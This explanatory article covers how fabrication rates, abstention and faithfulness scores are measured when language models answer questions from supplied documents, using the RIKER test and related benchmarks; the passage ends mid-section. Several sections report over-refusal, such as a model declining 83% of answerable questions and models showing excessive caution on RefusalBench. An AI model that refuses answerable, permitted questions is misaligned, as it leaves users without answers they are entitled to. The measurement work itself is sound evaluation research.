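# How fabrication rates are measured in long-context question answering, and how they differ from faithfulness and grounding scores

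## What can go wrong when a model answers from documents

People use language models at work to answer questions about files they supply, such as contracts, personnel records and reports. If the files don't contain the answer, a useful reply says so. A made-up figure does harm because it looks exactly like a real one. The fabrication rate is how often a model gives a specific answer when the documents don't contain one. Faithfulness and grounding scores also describe how closely a model's replies keep to its documents, but they cover different questions and compare different things.

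Suppose a property company gives a model 369 documents: 37 leases, 216 reports by sales agents on their dealings with prospects, and 116 staff reviews. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) uses a test collection with this mix. The paper introduced RIKER, a method for generating test documents from a database of invented facts. In this example, one lease is for a tenant named Ruth Calder, at $2,400 a month, and the name Owen Pratt appears nowhere in the documents. A user asks how much rent each of them pays per month.

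The question about Calder is an answerable question, meaning that its answer is in the documents or can be worked out from them, as the length of a lease can be worked out from its start and end dates. The question about Pratt is a probe question, which the tester knows can't be answered from the documents in either way.

### How the documents reach the model

Models process text as tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, so 128,000 tokens is roughly 96,000 words. The count depends on the language and on how each model divides text, so the same 369 documents contain slightly more tokens for one model than for another.

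The context window is the most text a model can work with at once, including the instructions, the documents, the conversation so far and the reply, along with any reasoning the model writes before answering. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, lists windows of one million tokens for its recent models and 200,000 for the others. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Context length is the amount of text that a user or tester supplies with the question. As that text grows, models recall details less accurately, even when it fits in the window, a decline Anthropic calls "context rot".

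The company in the example could put all 369 documents into the prompt, or it could run a search first and give the model only the passages that seem relevant, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the tradeoffs. With the full text, a model can compare facts across the whole collection, but it may overlook a fact because of where it sits in the prompt, and long prompts are expensive. At the prices the paper used for one large model, reading 100,000 tokens cost about 2.8 cents, while an attempt with retrieved passages, at 2,600 tokens of input, cost less than a tenth of a cent. Retrieval is cheaper, but it depends on the search finding the passages the model needs.

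The search step complicates the measurement of fabrication. If it misses Calder's lease, the model should abstain because the retrieved passages don't give the rent, even though the collection does. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that 55.4% of the questions in their sample from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, came with passages that had too little information to answer them. The stronger models of that year, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the passages were sufficient but often gave wrong answers when they were not.

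Some systems can recover from a failed search only if the model abstains. Self-Route, which Chen and colleagues describe, first gives the model retrieved passages and supplies the full text only if the model replies that the question is unanswerable. If the model instead invents an answer, such as the rent in a lease, it never receives the full document. Roig avoided this complication by putting every document into the prompt, so no error in the results can come from a search.

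### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Made-up output is usually called "hallucination", a word that covers two faults: a reply can be false about the world, or it can lack support in the source the model was given. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test of machine-written summaries, gives an example with only the second fault. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is true, but it is still a hallucination by the paper's definition because it contradicts the passage.

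Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a reply is a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarization might well call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who studies general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

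Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the input sentence, and then to summarization, where it included unsupported statements even if they were correct. Once models were answering questions without a document, the term came to cover factual errors as well. Current definitions differ. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) emphasizes content that is plausible but not factual, whereas the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes any mismatch with either the input or the real world. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as output inconsistent with the input or with the model's training data, and treat factual error as a separate problem. Under their definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training text is wrong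 but is not hallucinating.

When a question is about supplied documents, those documents are the natural standard for judging the answer. Calder's rent is whatever her lease gives. Pratt's rent is harder to judge because the documents don't give it. Liu and colleagues propose calling a reply a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a chosen record of the truth. A claim that the record cannot settle is "unknown" and does not count. Suppose the model gives Pratt's rent as $1,950. If the 369 documents are only some of the company's files, the claim is unknown, because Pratt's lease may be in another folder. It is false only if the record is complete, as it is when a tester has generated every tenant from a database. The fabrication rate includes the $1,950 in both cases, because nothing in the documents supports it. The rate therefore measures missing support, not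 whether the figure is true of some real Owen Pratt.

### Abstention and the five outcomes

The model should abstain when asked about Pratt. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer, which includes refusing dangerous requests. For questions about documents, a narrower definition is enough, in which an abstention is a reply that the answer is unknown, not in the documents or not applicable. A model may also write that it cannot find Owen Pratt but that the rent is probably around $2,000. Wen and colleagues would class this as partial abstention, and a tester needs a rule for scoring such replies.

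A test can produce many thousands of replies, far too many for people to read, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's replies. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, the judge receives the question and the reply and decides whether the reply is an abstention. Under its instructions, both a plain "I don't know" and a reply that points out what is wrong with the question count as abstentions.

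Judges can also check whether a document supports a reply, but they make mistakes. Bao and colleagues tested several on hand-labelled summaries, and the best GPT judge reached a balanced accuracy of about 58%, where guessing would score 50%. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers deliberately chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the figure doesn't show how well judges do on ordinary cases. RIKER uses fixed rules instead of a judge to compare each reply with the ground truth, meaning the record of correct answers.

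Two kinds of question and three kinds of reply leave five possible outcomes, no matter who does the grading. Wen and colleagues use the same grid for abstention in general.

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question (Calder's rent) | "$2,400": correct answer | "$2,700": wrong answer | "Not in the documents": over-refusal |
| Probe question (Pratt's rent) | Cannot occur | "$1,950": invented answer | "Not in the documents": correct abstention |

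Whether a model can give a true answer that is missing from the documents depends on how the tester builds the questions. If they are about real people and places, the model may know the answer from training or guess it correctly. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. Asking about tenants who exist only in a database almost entirely removes this possibility, because a model cannot have learned facts about them.

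The wrong answer about Calder, $2,700, may come from a neighbouring lease, or the model may have invented it, as it did Pratt's $1,950. The fabrication rate excludes it either way, because a tester who sees only a wrong figure on an answerable question cannot easily tell a misreading from an invention. The distinction is easier to make on a probe question, which has no correct figure to misread.

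Both rows matter, because a model can do well on one by doing badly on the other. A model that always abstained would have a fabrication rate of zero but be useless. Bang and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in 2024 models, using tests without documents. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 83% of questions that Wikipedia answers. When asked about things that do not exist, it answered only 13% of the questions as if they did. Mistral Nemo's rates were 1% and 83%, respectively. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on questions with flawed source documents and found both overconfidence and excessive caution. On tasks with several documents, even the leading models of the time refused correctly in less than half of cases.

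### Which outcomes each score covers

Six scores are common in work on answering questions from documents. Four are counts over the table's cells, and the other two assess the response text.

- The fabrication rate uses only the probe row: it is the share of probe questions that end in an invented answer.
- The over-refusal rate uses only the answerable row and is the share of those questions that end in an abstention.
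- Grounding accuracy is the share of answerable questions that end in a correct answer, so a wrong answer and an abstention lower it equally.
- Combined faithfulness pools the two rows and treats a correct answer about Calder and an abstention about Pratt as equal successes.
- Claim-based faithfulness is the share of statements in a response that the documents support, whichever row the question belongs to.
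- A support score is a single judgement of whether the documents back the response as a whole, again regardless of the row.

These names are narrower than common usage, in which "faithfulness" and "grounding" each refer to several of the measurements. Roig uses "grounding" for accuracy on questions that a single document can answer (grounding accuracy in the list above). In other tests, "grounding" or "groundedness" means a support score. Roig uses "faithfulness" for combined faithfulness, with probe questions in the pool. Bao and colleagues call a text unfaithful when it does not adhere to its input, and their test contains no probe questions.

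These usages differ enough that the same reply can pass under one and fail under another. A reply that accurately describes the dates and parties of Ruth Calder's lease but leaves out the rent can have perfect claim-based faithfulness, yet it adds nothing to grounding accuracy.

RIKER also includes questions that draw on many documents, such as how many leases one landlord holds. Roig reports those separately, because an error there may come from a missed document or an arithmetic mistake. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), a larger follow-up, applies the same definitions to 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Roig ran those tests around Christmas 2025, so the results don't cover today's strongest systems.

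## How questions with no answer in the documents are built

The reliability of a fabrication rate depends on how well the tester has verified that the answers are missing. A tester can show that a question is answerable by pointing to the sentence that answers it, but showing that a probe question has no answer requires ruling out every sentence in the collection, which for the property company means 369 documents. If Owen Pratt were listed as a co-tenant on the last page of someone else's lease, a model could find his rent there, and the tester would count a correct answer as a fabrication.

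A tester can make sure that an answer is missing by generating the documents, taking a passage out of existing ones, having people write questions that a passage almost answers, or asking about something that does not exist. The choice affects the measured fabrication rate, because models detect some kinds of missing answer much more easily than others.

### Documents generated from a database

Test makers usually start with documents and then pay people to work out the correct answers. In RIKER, Roig reversed this order by establishing the facts before creating any documents.

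A program first generates names, dates, amounts and other details and puts them into shared lists, which Roig calls global entity pools. One pool, for example, contains the names of sales agents. The program then draws on the pools to decide who rents from whom and which agent closed which lease, and it stores the result in a database. For each lease, the database lists the parties, dates, amounts and clauses. It also lists the clauses missing from the lease, so the tester later knows what each document leaves out.

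Next, the program turns the database into documents by filling in templates. It varies the language from formal to casual, reorders the sections, includes or omits optional clauses, and changes the standard wording. The rent might appear near the top of Ruth Calder's lease in stiff legal English and near the end of another lease in plain words.

Templates, not a language model, generate all of this text. Roig chose this approach because earlier research found that smaller models are biased towards data they generated themselves. Templates also keep the probe questions unanswerable. A language model writing Calder's lease might add a pet deposit because leases often have one, and the database would then be wrong about what the lease contains.

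Finally, the program generates the questions from the database. It can look up Calder's rent directly. For a broader question, such as the total rent one landlord receives in a given month, it calculates the answer with a database query. Nobody has to read the documents to find the correct answers.

The documents also have to agree. If a program made up each document separately, two staff reviews could give the same employee different managers, and a question about that employee's manager would have no single answer. In RIKER, leases, field reports and staff reviews all draw on the same pools, so the agent who closed a lease is also the agent in the field report about it and an employee with a staff review. Roig calls this a "Coherent Simulated Universe". Shared pools also help with absent names, because a name the program has not used is missing from the whole collection.

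A tester who changes the program's random starting number gets a new collection with different names, dates and wording. This is useful because developers may train later models on text that includes published test questions, and a model that has memorized the old collection has no advantage on the new one. Roig notes that the protection depends on variety. With too few templates and names, a new collection would look much like the old one.

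Generated documents are tidier than real ones. Roig's have no scanning errors, inconsistent formatting or contradictions between files. In a real company, a pet deposit missing from a lease might be in a later email, so an employee might hesitate to conclude that there isn't one. Roig treats a good result on generated documents as necessary, but not sufficient, for reliable work on real ones.

### RIKER's two kinds of probe question

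RIKER has twelve question types, L01 to L12. Types L01 to L04 are about a single document, and L05 to L10 combine several. L11 and L12 are the probe questions, which make up about a tenth of the main test.

An L11 question is about a person or thing that appears nowhere in the collection. The program takes an unused name from a pool, so the name looks like those in the documents. If "Owen Pratt" is unused, the question could be "What is the monthly rent in Owen Pratt's lease?", and the correct reply is "Unknown" or an equivalent.

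An L12 question is about a real document that lacks an optional detail. Suppose Ruth Calder's lease has no pet clause, although some of the other 36 leases have one. The question could be "What is the pet deposit in Ruth Calder's lease?", and the correct reply is "N/A" or an equivalent.

A text search for "Owen Pratt" would find nothing, which is enough to show that the question about him has no answer in the documents. A search for "Ruth Calder" would find her lease, and a search for "pet deposit" would find other people's leases. To answer the question about her correctly, the model has to find her lease and notice that it has no pet deposit clause.

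The errors can also have different causes. No document gives a rent for Pratt, so Roig treats any specific figure as definitely invented. If a model gives Calder's pet deposit as $300, it may have taken the figure from the next lease in the prompt. That would be a reading mistake, like giving her rent as $2,700.

The line between L12 and the answerable questions isn't entirely clear either. L03 questions are about optional sections of a document, and Roig again uses the pet deposit as the example, noting that the answer may be "N/A". For a lease with no pet clause, the same question could count towards grounding accuracy as L03 or towards the fabrication rate as L12. A tester could keep the two scores separate by using L03 questions only for documents that contain the optional section.

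### Questions about existing text

Many tests use text that someone else wrote, so the tester has no database of what it contains. One way to make a question unanswerable is to remove a fact it depends on. *MuSiQue* (2021), the question set that Joren and colleagues used to study insufficient passages, has questions that take two to four steps to answer, each relying on a fact from Wikipedia. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. To make an unanswerable version, a program keeps the question the same, picks one step at random, and rebuilds the set of paragraphs so that none of them contains the answer to that step.

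In the running example, a tester could ask who supervises the agent who closed Calder's lease. The lease names the agent and a staff review names the supervisor, so removing the supervisor's name leaves the question with no answer. This is easy to do in 20 paragraphs, but in 369 documents that agree with one another, the name might appear dozens of times. The tester would also have to find passages that identify the supervisor in another way, such as by job title.

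Every unanswerable question in *MuSiQue* has an answerable twin, and a model gets no points for the pair if it misjudges whether the paragraphs are sufficient to answer either one. A model that always abstains therefore scores zero. One of the researchers checked 50 questions by hand and agreed with the label on 45. Errors in one label out of ten are a serious problem for measuring a good model, because its true fabrication rate may be lower than that.

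Another solution is to have people write questions that a passage almost answers. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang used this method for the test set SQuAD 2.0, described in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018). They paid online workers to write more than 50,000 questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, and a hasty reader may answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

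These conditions make it harder to spot an unanswerable question from its vocabulary alone. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared the workers' questions with two kinds generated by a program: existing questions paired with a different paragraph from the same article, and existing questions with a name, number or other word replaced. They trained and tested the same systems on each set. The best system scored 67.6 out of 100 with the workers' questions, 83.0 with the mismatched paragraphs and 89.6 with the replaced words. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct one, and gives full marks for abstaining on unanswerable questions.

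By this standard, L12 is the better designed of RIKER's probes. Calder's name and the words "pet deposit" both occur in the collection, and other leases contain plausible wrong answers. L11 questions also have plausible wrong answers, since every lease states a rent, but a simple word search could show that the name is missing, suggesting that the question has no answer.

Human writers also make mistakes. When the researchers inspected 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable, they found that the paragraph answered 7 of them. If that share held throughout, a model that made no errors would still appear to have a fabrication rate of about 7%.

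Both test sets are older than today's models but still in use. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 questions from each, along with 1,000 from a set that includes questions nobody can answer definitively. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Before a model wrote its first word, the researchers compared its preference for starting an answer with its preference for starting an abstention. On average, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41%.

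Another drawback of Wikipedia is that models have usually read it in training. For *RAG-ConfusionQA*, Peng, Nian and colleagues (2024) instead used news articles from 2024 and preferred those published after the tested models' training data ended. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, list the claims in each article. They then blanked out part of the list and had the model fill in the gaps without seeing the article. After several rounds, the list contained invented claims that fitted the story. The model removed any claims that the article supported, wrote a question about each remaining claim, and discarded questions that the article could answer.

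The guarantee here rests on a language model's judgement. People checked a sample of the questions and found that about 95% had the right label. Having a person confirm every probe question gives a stronger guarantee but takes a long time. Testers can save effort by checking only the questions to which at least one model has already given a specific answer, but this makes the test harder, and its rate overstates how often models invent answers in ordinary use. Recent news offers protection only until developers train new models on it.

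### Questions about things that do not exist

Some tests use no documents and ask about things that do not exist. They measure whether a model can recognize the limits of what it learned in training. This skill is related to, but different from, recognizing that the files don't contain an answer, which the question about Calder's landlord requires. The tests are still useful for building probe questions because they show how much the choice of name matters.

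Bang and colleagues made up names in two ways. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they mixed words from real names, which produced an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". They checked the results against a database of more than 145,000 species records or a list of 250,000 medicines. For businesses, events and products, they used language models to generate names. Models often recognized names they had generated, so the researchers used two models to generate names and a third to combine them. They then searched the web to check that the combined name wasn't already in use.

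The table gives the share of questions on which models from 2024 treated the non-existent thing as real.

| Model | Names mixed from real ones | Names from language models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61.0% | 20.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Every model accepted the mixed names about three to five times as often as the other names. Subject matter may explain part of the gap, since one group consists of species and medicines and the other includes restaurants and headphones. Because the rates differ so much, GPT-4o's average of 42% doesn't describe either group well.

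The model's training also matters. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) adapted the same test for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B accepted 94% of the non-existent names. Bang and colleagues had measured 49% for the instruction-trained version, although the two set-ups were not identical.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, mixed real names on a larger scale to produce more than 60,000 non-existent terms and names. They made terms by joining parts of real words and putting the result into a real phrase. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". They made names of events, places and creative works by attaching a common pattern to a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner".

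They then searched for each result in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books, academic papers and code with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discarded any that appeared there. A name's absence from Dolma is strong evidence that it does not exist, but not proof, because the collection may lack some real names and contains nothing from after 2023.

Jung and Gonen asked about each made-up item in four ways: whether it exists, what it means, when it dates from and where it is from. An LLM judge decided whether each reply was an abstention, and the hallucination rate was the share of replies that were not. Across six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the rate was 33.4% for questions about what the item meant, which took its existence for granted, and 16.2% for questions about whether it existed.

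For some models the difference was much greater. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on its low reasoning setting, failed to abstain on 4% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but on 55% when asked what they meant. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of about 29% on both questions for events, places and creative works.

The low rates of some models may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer rather than an ability to tell real things from invented ones. Jung and Gonen also asked about common real concepts, and the three models that abstained most on the invented ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) tended to abstain more on the real ones too. This reluctance is easiest to detect when the answerable questions have the same form as the probe questions. For L12, that means asking about the pet deposit in leases that have one.

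Even an abstention can contain invented material. The researchers read 64 abstentions closely and found false information in 11 of them, usually because the model declined to answer and then described something related.

### Hard cases

Some probe questions have no answer in the documents and still don't give a clear measurement of invention.

Some questions use a name close to a real one in the documents. Suppose the collection has a lease for Owen Platt at $1,950 a month. If a user asks about Owen Pratt and the model replies "$1,950", it has probably confused the two names. It may also have correctly treated "Pratt" as a typo, though a careful reply would mention the different spelling. Either way, the answer counts toward the fabrication rate.

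Roig describes no check for unused names that resemble used ones, so some L11 errors could come from confusing similar names. The database contains every tenant's rent, so a tester can check whether the model's figure matches the rent of someone with a similar name. If it does, confusion is probably the explanation. A tester could also take the close matches out of the main set and report them separately. They are worth testing because people misspell names.

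SQuAD 2.0 has many questions of this sort. In the sample Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected, 21% of the questions depended on swapping one name, number or date for another. In one case, the passage gives a sea-level forecast from a third report, and the question asks for the forecast in the fourth. About half of the systems' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answer the worker had marked in the paragraph. The systems of 2018 answered by selecting words from the paragraph, so they could misattribute a fact but not make one up. A current language model can do both, and a count of wrong answers does not distinguish between the two errors.

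A model may know the missing answer from training. If a tester removes the paragraph that gives a composer's birthplace and the model supplies the right city from memory, the answer counts toward the fabrication rate even though it is true. Whether it is a fault depends on the task. Someone preparing for a quiz would be happy with an answer from memory, but a lawyer who needs to know what a contract contains would not.

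*MuSiQue* partly protects against this by dropping many questions whose first step a model could answer without reading anything. But it used small models from around 2020 to find those questions, and today's models remember far more of Wikipedia. Joren and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is large, and invented tenants are the surest way to avoid it.

Some questions assume something false. For example, a user might ask, "Why did Ruth Calder's rent go up to $2,900?" when her lease gives the rent as $2,400 and mentions no increase. The best reply corrects the mistake and may well include the $2,400 figure. A scoring rule that accepts only "Unknown" would count that reply as a fabrication. Peng and colleagues therefore separate false premises from facts that the document does not mention, and they put ambiguous questions in a third category. They cite earlier work that found false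 assumptions in about a quarter of natural questions.

Most probe questions contain a milder false assumption. "What is the monthly rent in Owen Pratt's lease?" implies that Pratt has a lease. A user could instead ask, "Is there a lease for Owen Pratt, and if so, what is the rent?" Jung and Gonen found a gap between questions about meaning and questions about existence, which suggests that the second wording would produce fewer invented answers. But they tested models without documents, so a tester would need to try both wordings on the same files to check this.

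If an invented name sounds odd, a model may decline to answer for that reason alone. Declining to describe a medicine called "Clutterine" shows little about how the model would respond if a user misremembered an ordinary name. Jung and Gonen had two people compare a sample of their inventions with rare real examples. The raters found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as the real ones, and the invented names of events, places and works about as plausible but less specific. RIKER has an advantage here because "Owen Pratt" and "Ruth Calder" come from the same kind of list, so the names themselves don't show which one is missing from the documents.

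### Why one rate for L11 and L12 is hard to interpret

In both RIKER studies, the fabrication rate is the error rate on L11 and L12 questions combined. In the follow-up, Roig describes it as the cleanest signal of a model's tendency to invent information, because any specific answer about a non-existent entity must be made up. That argument holds for L11, apart from the occasional near-match name, but not for L12, where the lease is real and the wrong figure may come from another document. The first paper's analysis describes all the probe questions as being about non-existent entities, although it defines L12 questions as being about real documents with something missing.

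A combined rate can therefore hide large differences between models. Suppose one model gives a specific answer to 5% of L11 questions, which ask about tenants who do not exist, and 35% of L12 questions, which ask about clauses missing from a lease. Another model does so for 20% of each. With equal numbers of the two types, both models have a fabrication rate of 20%. But the first would be better for a company that often searches for unfamiliar names, and the second for one that mostly checks the terms of known leases.

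The combined rate also depends on the mix of questions. If four-fifths of the probe questions were L11, the first model's rate would fall from 20% to 11%, while the second model's would stay at 20%. Reporting L11 and L12 separately, with the number of questions of each type, would avoid this. For L12, a tester could also use the database to count how many of the wrong figures appear in another tenant's lease, to estimate roughly how many errors were misreadings.

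## How a reply is judged to be invented

To calculate a fabrication rate, a person or a program has to label each reply as an abstention or an invented answer. Suppose a tester asks for the monthly rent in Owen Pratt's lease. The reply "I found no lease for Owen Pratt. Final answer: Unknown." is clearly an abstention, but "probably around $2,000" is harder to label. Testers who apply different rules can get very different rates from the same replies.

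### Matching replies against an answer key

To find the answer in a model's reply, the program that applies RIKER's fixed rules relies on formatting instructions in the question. Roig's two examples are "Reply with only the number" and an instruction to put the answer after the words "Final answer:".

The program then compares the answer with the ground truth. Names and yes-or-no answers must match exactly. The program ignores formatting differences in numbers, such as "$2,400" and "2400", and the order of items in lists. For some other answers, it accepts a set of known equivalents. On a probe question, it accepts "Unknown" (L11), "N/A" (L12) or an equivalent, and counts any other answer as a fabrication.

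The main benefit of fixed rules is consistency, because the same reply always gets the same score. An LLM judge may be less consistent, and Roig cites research that identified 12 biases in such judges, including one related to reply length and one that favours the judge's own output. Fixed rules are also fast. Roig's first study processed more than 21 billion tokens, and he considers LLM judges impractically slow at that scale.

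Asking for a final answer also settles how to score many mixed replies. If a model writes that other tenants pay about $2,000 and then ends with "Final answer: Unknown", a program that reads only the last line will record an abstention. But the program will miss the $2,000 figure, which a user might still copy into a spreadsheet.

Unexpected wording is a bigger problem. "No such tenant" and "The lease doesn't mention one" are both abstentions, but the program recognizes only the phrasings its author anticipated, and Roig doesn't list them. The program would count any other abstention as a fabrication.

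Some replies are hard even for a person to label. If a tester asks about the pet deposit in Ruth Calder's lease, which has no pet clause, "None" could mean that the lease gives no figure or that Calder owes nothing. "$0" could mean the same, but it is also a specific figure, and a model told to reply with only a number might well give it. Roig also doesn't specify whether "N/A" is acceptable when the answer key has "Unknown".

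Mislabelled abstentions matter most for the best models. Lewis (2026), in partnership with Roig's company, Kamiwaza, tested 91 models in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*. The best, a version of Qwen3.5 that reasons before answering, was correct on 99.7% of probe questions with 32,000 tokens of documents. If the program failed to recognize three abstentions in every thousand replies, those would account for all of the model's errors. The same three would barely change a fabrication rate of 40%.

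A tester can check for unrecognized abstentions by reading the replies that the program labelled as invented, which are few for a good model. Neither of Roig's papers reports such a check. Because the program uses fixed rules, a tester who finds any such abstentions can easily add the missing phrases and rescore the saved replies.

### Replies cut off at the length limit

Some replies never reach a final answer because the model repeats itself until it hits the maximum length. In Roig's first study, that limit ranged from about 25,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, so a reply that reached it was probably stuck in a loop. The testing software cut off the reply, recorded it and moved on to the next question.

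Neither of Roig's papers states whether a cut-off reply to a probe question counts as a fabrication. In the first study, the shares of probe questions that each model answered correctly and that led to a fabrication add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so there is no third category for replies without an answer. In the follow-up, Roig likewise defines the fabrication rate as the error rate on probe questions, and reports cut-off replies separately as a percentage of all replies.

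On the simplest reading, a cut-off reply counts as an error, and so as a fabrication, even if the model invented nothing. The program may instead leave such replies out of the calculation.

How cut-off replies are counted probably has little effect on most of the first study's results. Roig found that, for most models, fewer than 0.5% of replies to probe questions and single-document questions ended in a loop. But half a percentage point is a lot for a model with a fabrication rate of 1%, and a model that loops often could appear to invent answers when it is failing to finish them. Testers could avoid the ambiguity by reporting cut-off replies to probe questions separately.

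### Asking another model to judge

An LLM judge can recognize an abstention even if nobody anticipated its wording. It still needs a definition of abstention, and researchers have chosen different ones.

*AbstentionBench* defines abstention broadly because it covers many kinds of question. Its 20 question sets include MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0, along with medical questions, moral dilemmas and maths problems with key information removed. More than 35,000 of the questions are unanswerable. A reply counts as an abstention if it avoids answering directly, and expressing uncertainty or caveats can be enough. A detailed reply can also count if it answers only part of the question. The judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, labels each reply as an abstention or not.

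*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for questions about made-up things, which models answer without any supplied documents. Any reply that commits to a specific value is a hallucination, and a non-committal reply is a refusal. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, has to choose one of these two labels. The questions cover 15 kinds of fact, such as who runs a company or which constellation a star belongs to, with 200 questions of each kind.

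Neither label means "correct", so a lucky guess would also count as a hallucination. Such guesses were unlikely, because a comparison with Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata, found no clash with a real name in 2,995 of the 3,000 questions.

With this rule, Lu and colleagues found that models invented answers more often for some kinds of fact than for others. They measured how well a simple formula could turn a model's internal representation of a subject, such as a star, into its representation of the answer, such as a constellation. The better the formula worked for a kind of fact, the more often the model invented an answer, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across four small models. Lu and colleagues suggest that such facts make it easy for a model to produce a plausible answer even when it has no information about the subject. They haven't shown that this is the cause, but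 the pattern suggests that a fabrication rate depends partly on which facts the tester asks about.

The judge in *AbstentionBench* matched human labels on 88% of a sample of replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Lu and colleagues used Gemini as their judge, and it matched the human label on all 200 replies they checked at random.

Gemini may be the better judge, but the replies it judged were also easier to assess. Lu and colleagues told the models to answer in a single short phrase and stopped them after 64 tokens. *AbstentionBench* generally allowed 4,000 tokens, which leaves room for caveats and partial answers.

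A judge that is 88% accurate can badly distort a low fabrication rate. Suppose a model abstains on 90 of 100 probe questions and invents answers to the other 10, and the judge mislabels 12% of each group. It would wrongly label about 11 of the abstentions as invented and miss about one of the inventions. The measured rate would be about 20%, twice the true rate. If the true rate were 50%, the two kinds of error would cancel out. Real judges may make one kind of error more often than the other, so testers should report the two error rates separately.

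*AbstentionBench*, which covers models from 2025 and earlier, found that larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones, and that extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. The judge's accuracy also matters for these findings. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working through a question and then gave a definite answer, so a judge that sees the reasoning might label a reply differently from one that sees only the answer.

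### Four replies under two rules

The table applies both definitions to four possible replies about Pratt's rent. As before, the documents don't mention Owen Pratt, but they include a lease for Owen Platt at $1,950 a month. The middle column follows the broad definition in *AbstentionBench*, and the last column follows Lu and colleagues' strict rule.

| Reply | If expressing uncertainty counts as abstaining | If any specific figure counts as invented |
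|---|---|---|
| "The documents don't give a rent for Owen Pratt." | Abstention | Abstention |
| "I'm not certain, but it's probably about $2,000." | Abstention | Invented |
| "There is no lease for Owen Pratt. Similar flats cost $1,950, so he probably pays that." | Abstention | Invented |
| "Owen Platt pays $1,950 a month." | Invented | Invented |
| **Fabrication rate** | **25%** | **75%** |

Both definitions leave some cases to the judge. The broad definition requires a reply to avoid answering directly, and a judge could reasonably decide that "probably about $2,000" is a direct answer with a caveat. That would raise the rate in the middle column to 50%. Under the strict definition, a judge has to decide whether a model that hedges heavily has committed to a figure.

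The last reply is accurate about Platt but doesn't mention that Pratt is missing. The most useful reply would have been "There is no Owen Pratt, but Owen Platt pays $1,950." The broad definition would count that as an abstention, but a judge who applied the strict rule mechanically would count it as invented because it gives a specific figure.

Plain refusals are probably much more common in a good model's replies than in the table, but the choice of rule can still matter. Suppose that 85 of 100 replies are plain refusals, 6 are hedged guesses, 5 are refusals followed by a guess, and 4 are about Platt. The fabrication rate would be 4% under the broad definition and 15% under the strict rule.

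RIKER reduces the problem by requiring a final answer. A model that leans towards $2,000 has to write either "$2,000" or "Unknown", and the program labels that answer. This is closer to the strict rule, since a figure in the final answer counts as invented even if caveats come before it.

The strict rule also suits the fabrication rate, which measures how often replies give specific answers that the documents don't support. The rule's weakness is that it treats an openly uncertain guess the same as a confident falsehood, although a user is more likely to double-check the guess. Reporting hedged guesses separately would show how much of the rate they account for.

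### How far the judge's instructions move the labels

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much a judge's labels depend on its instructions. Three small models answered the same 300 general-knowledge questions, drawn from three public test sets, with no documents to read. Each question came with a short reference answer. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers, searching the web where necessary, and counted an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim.

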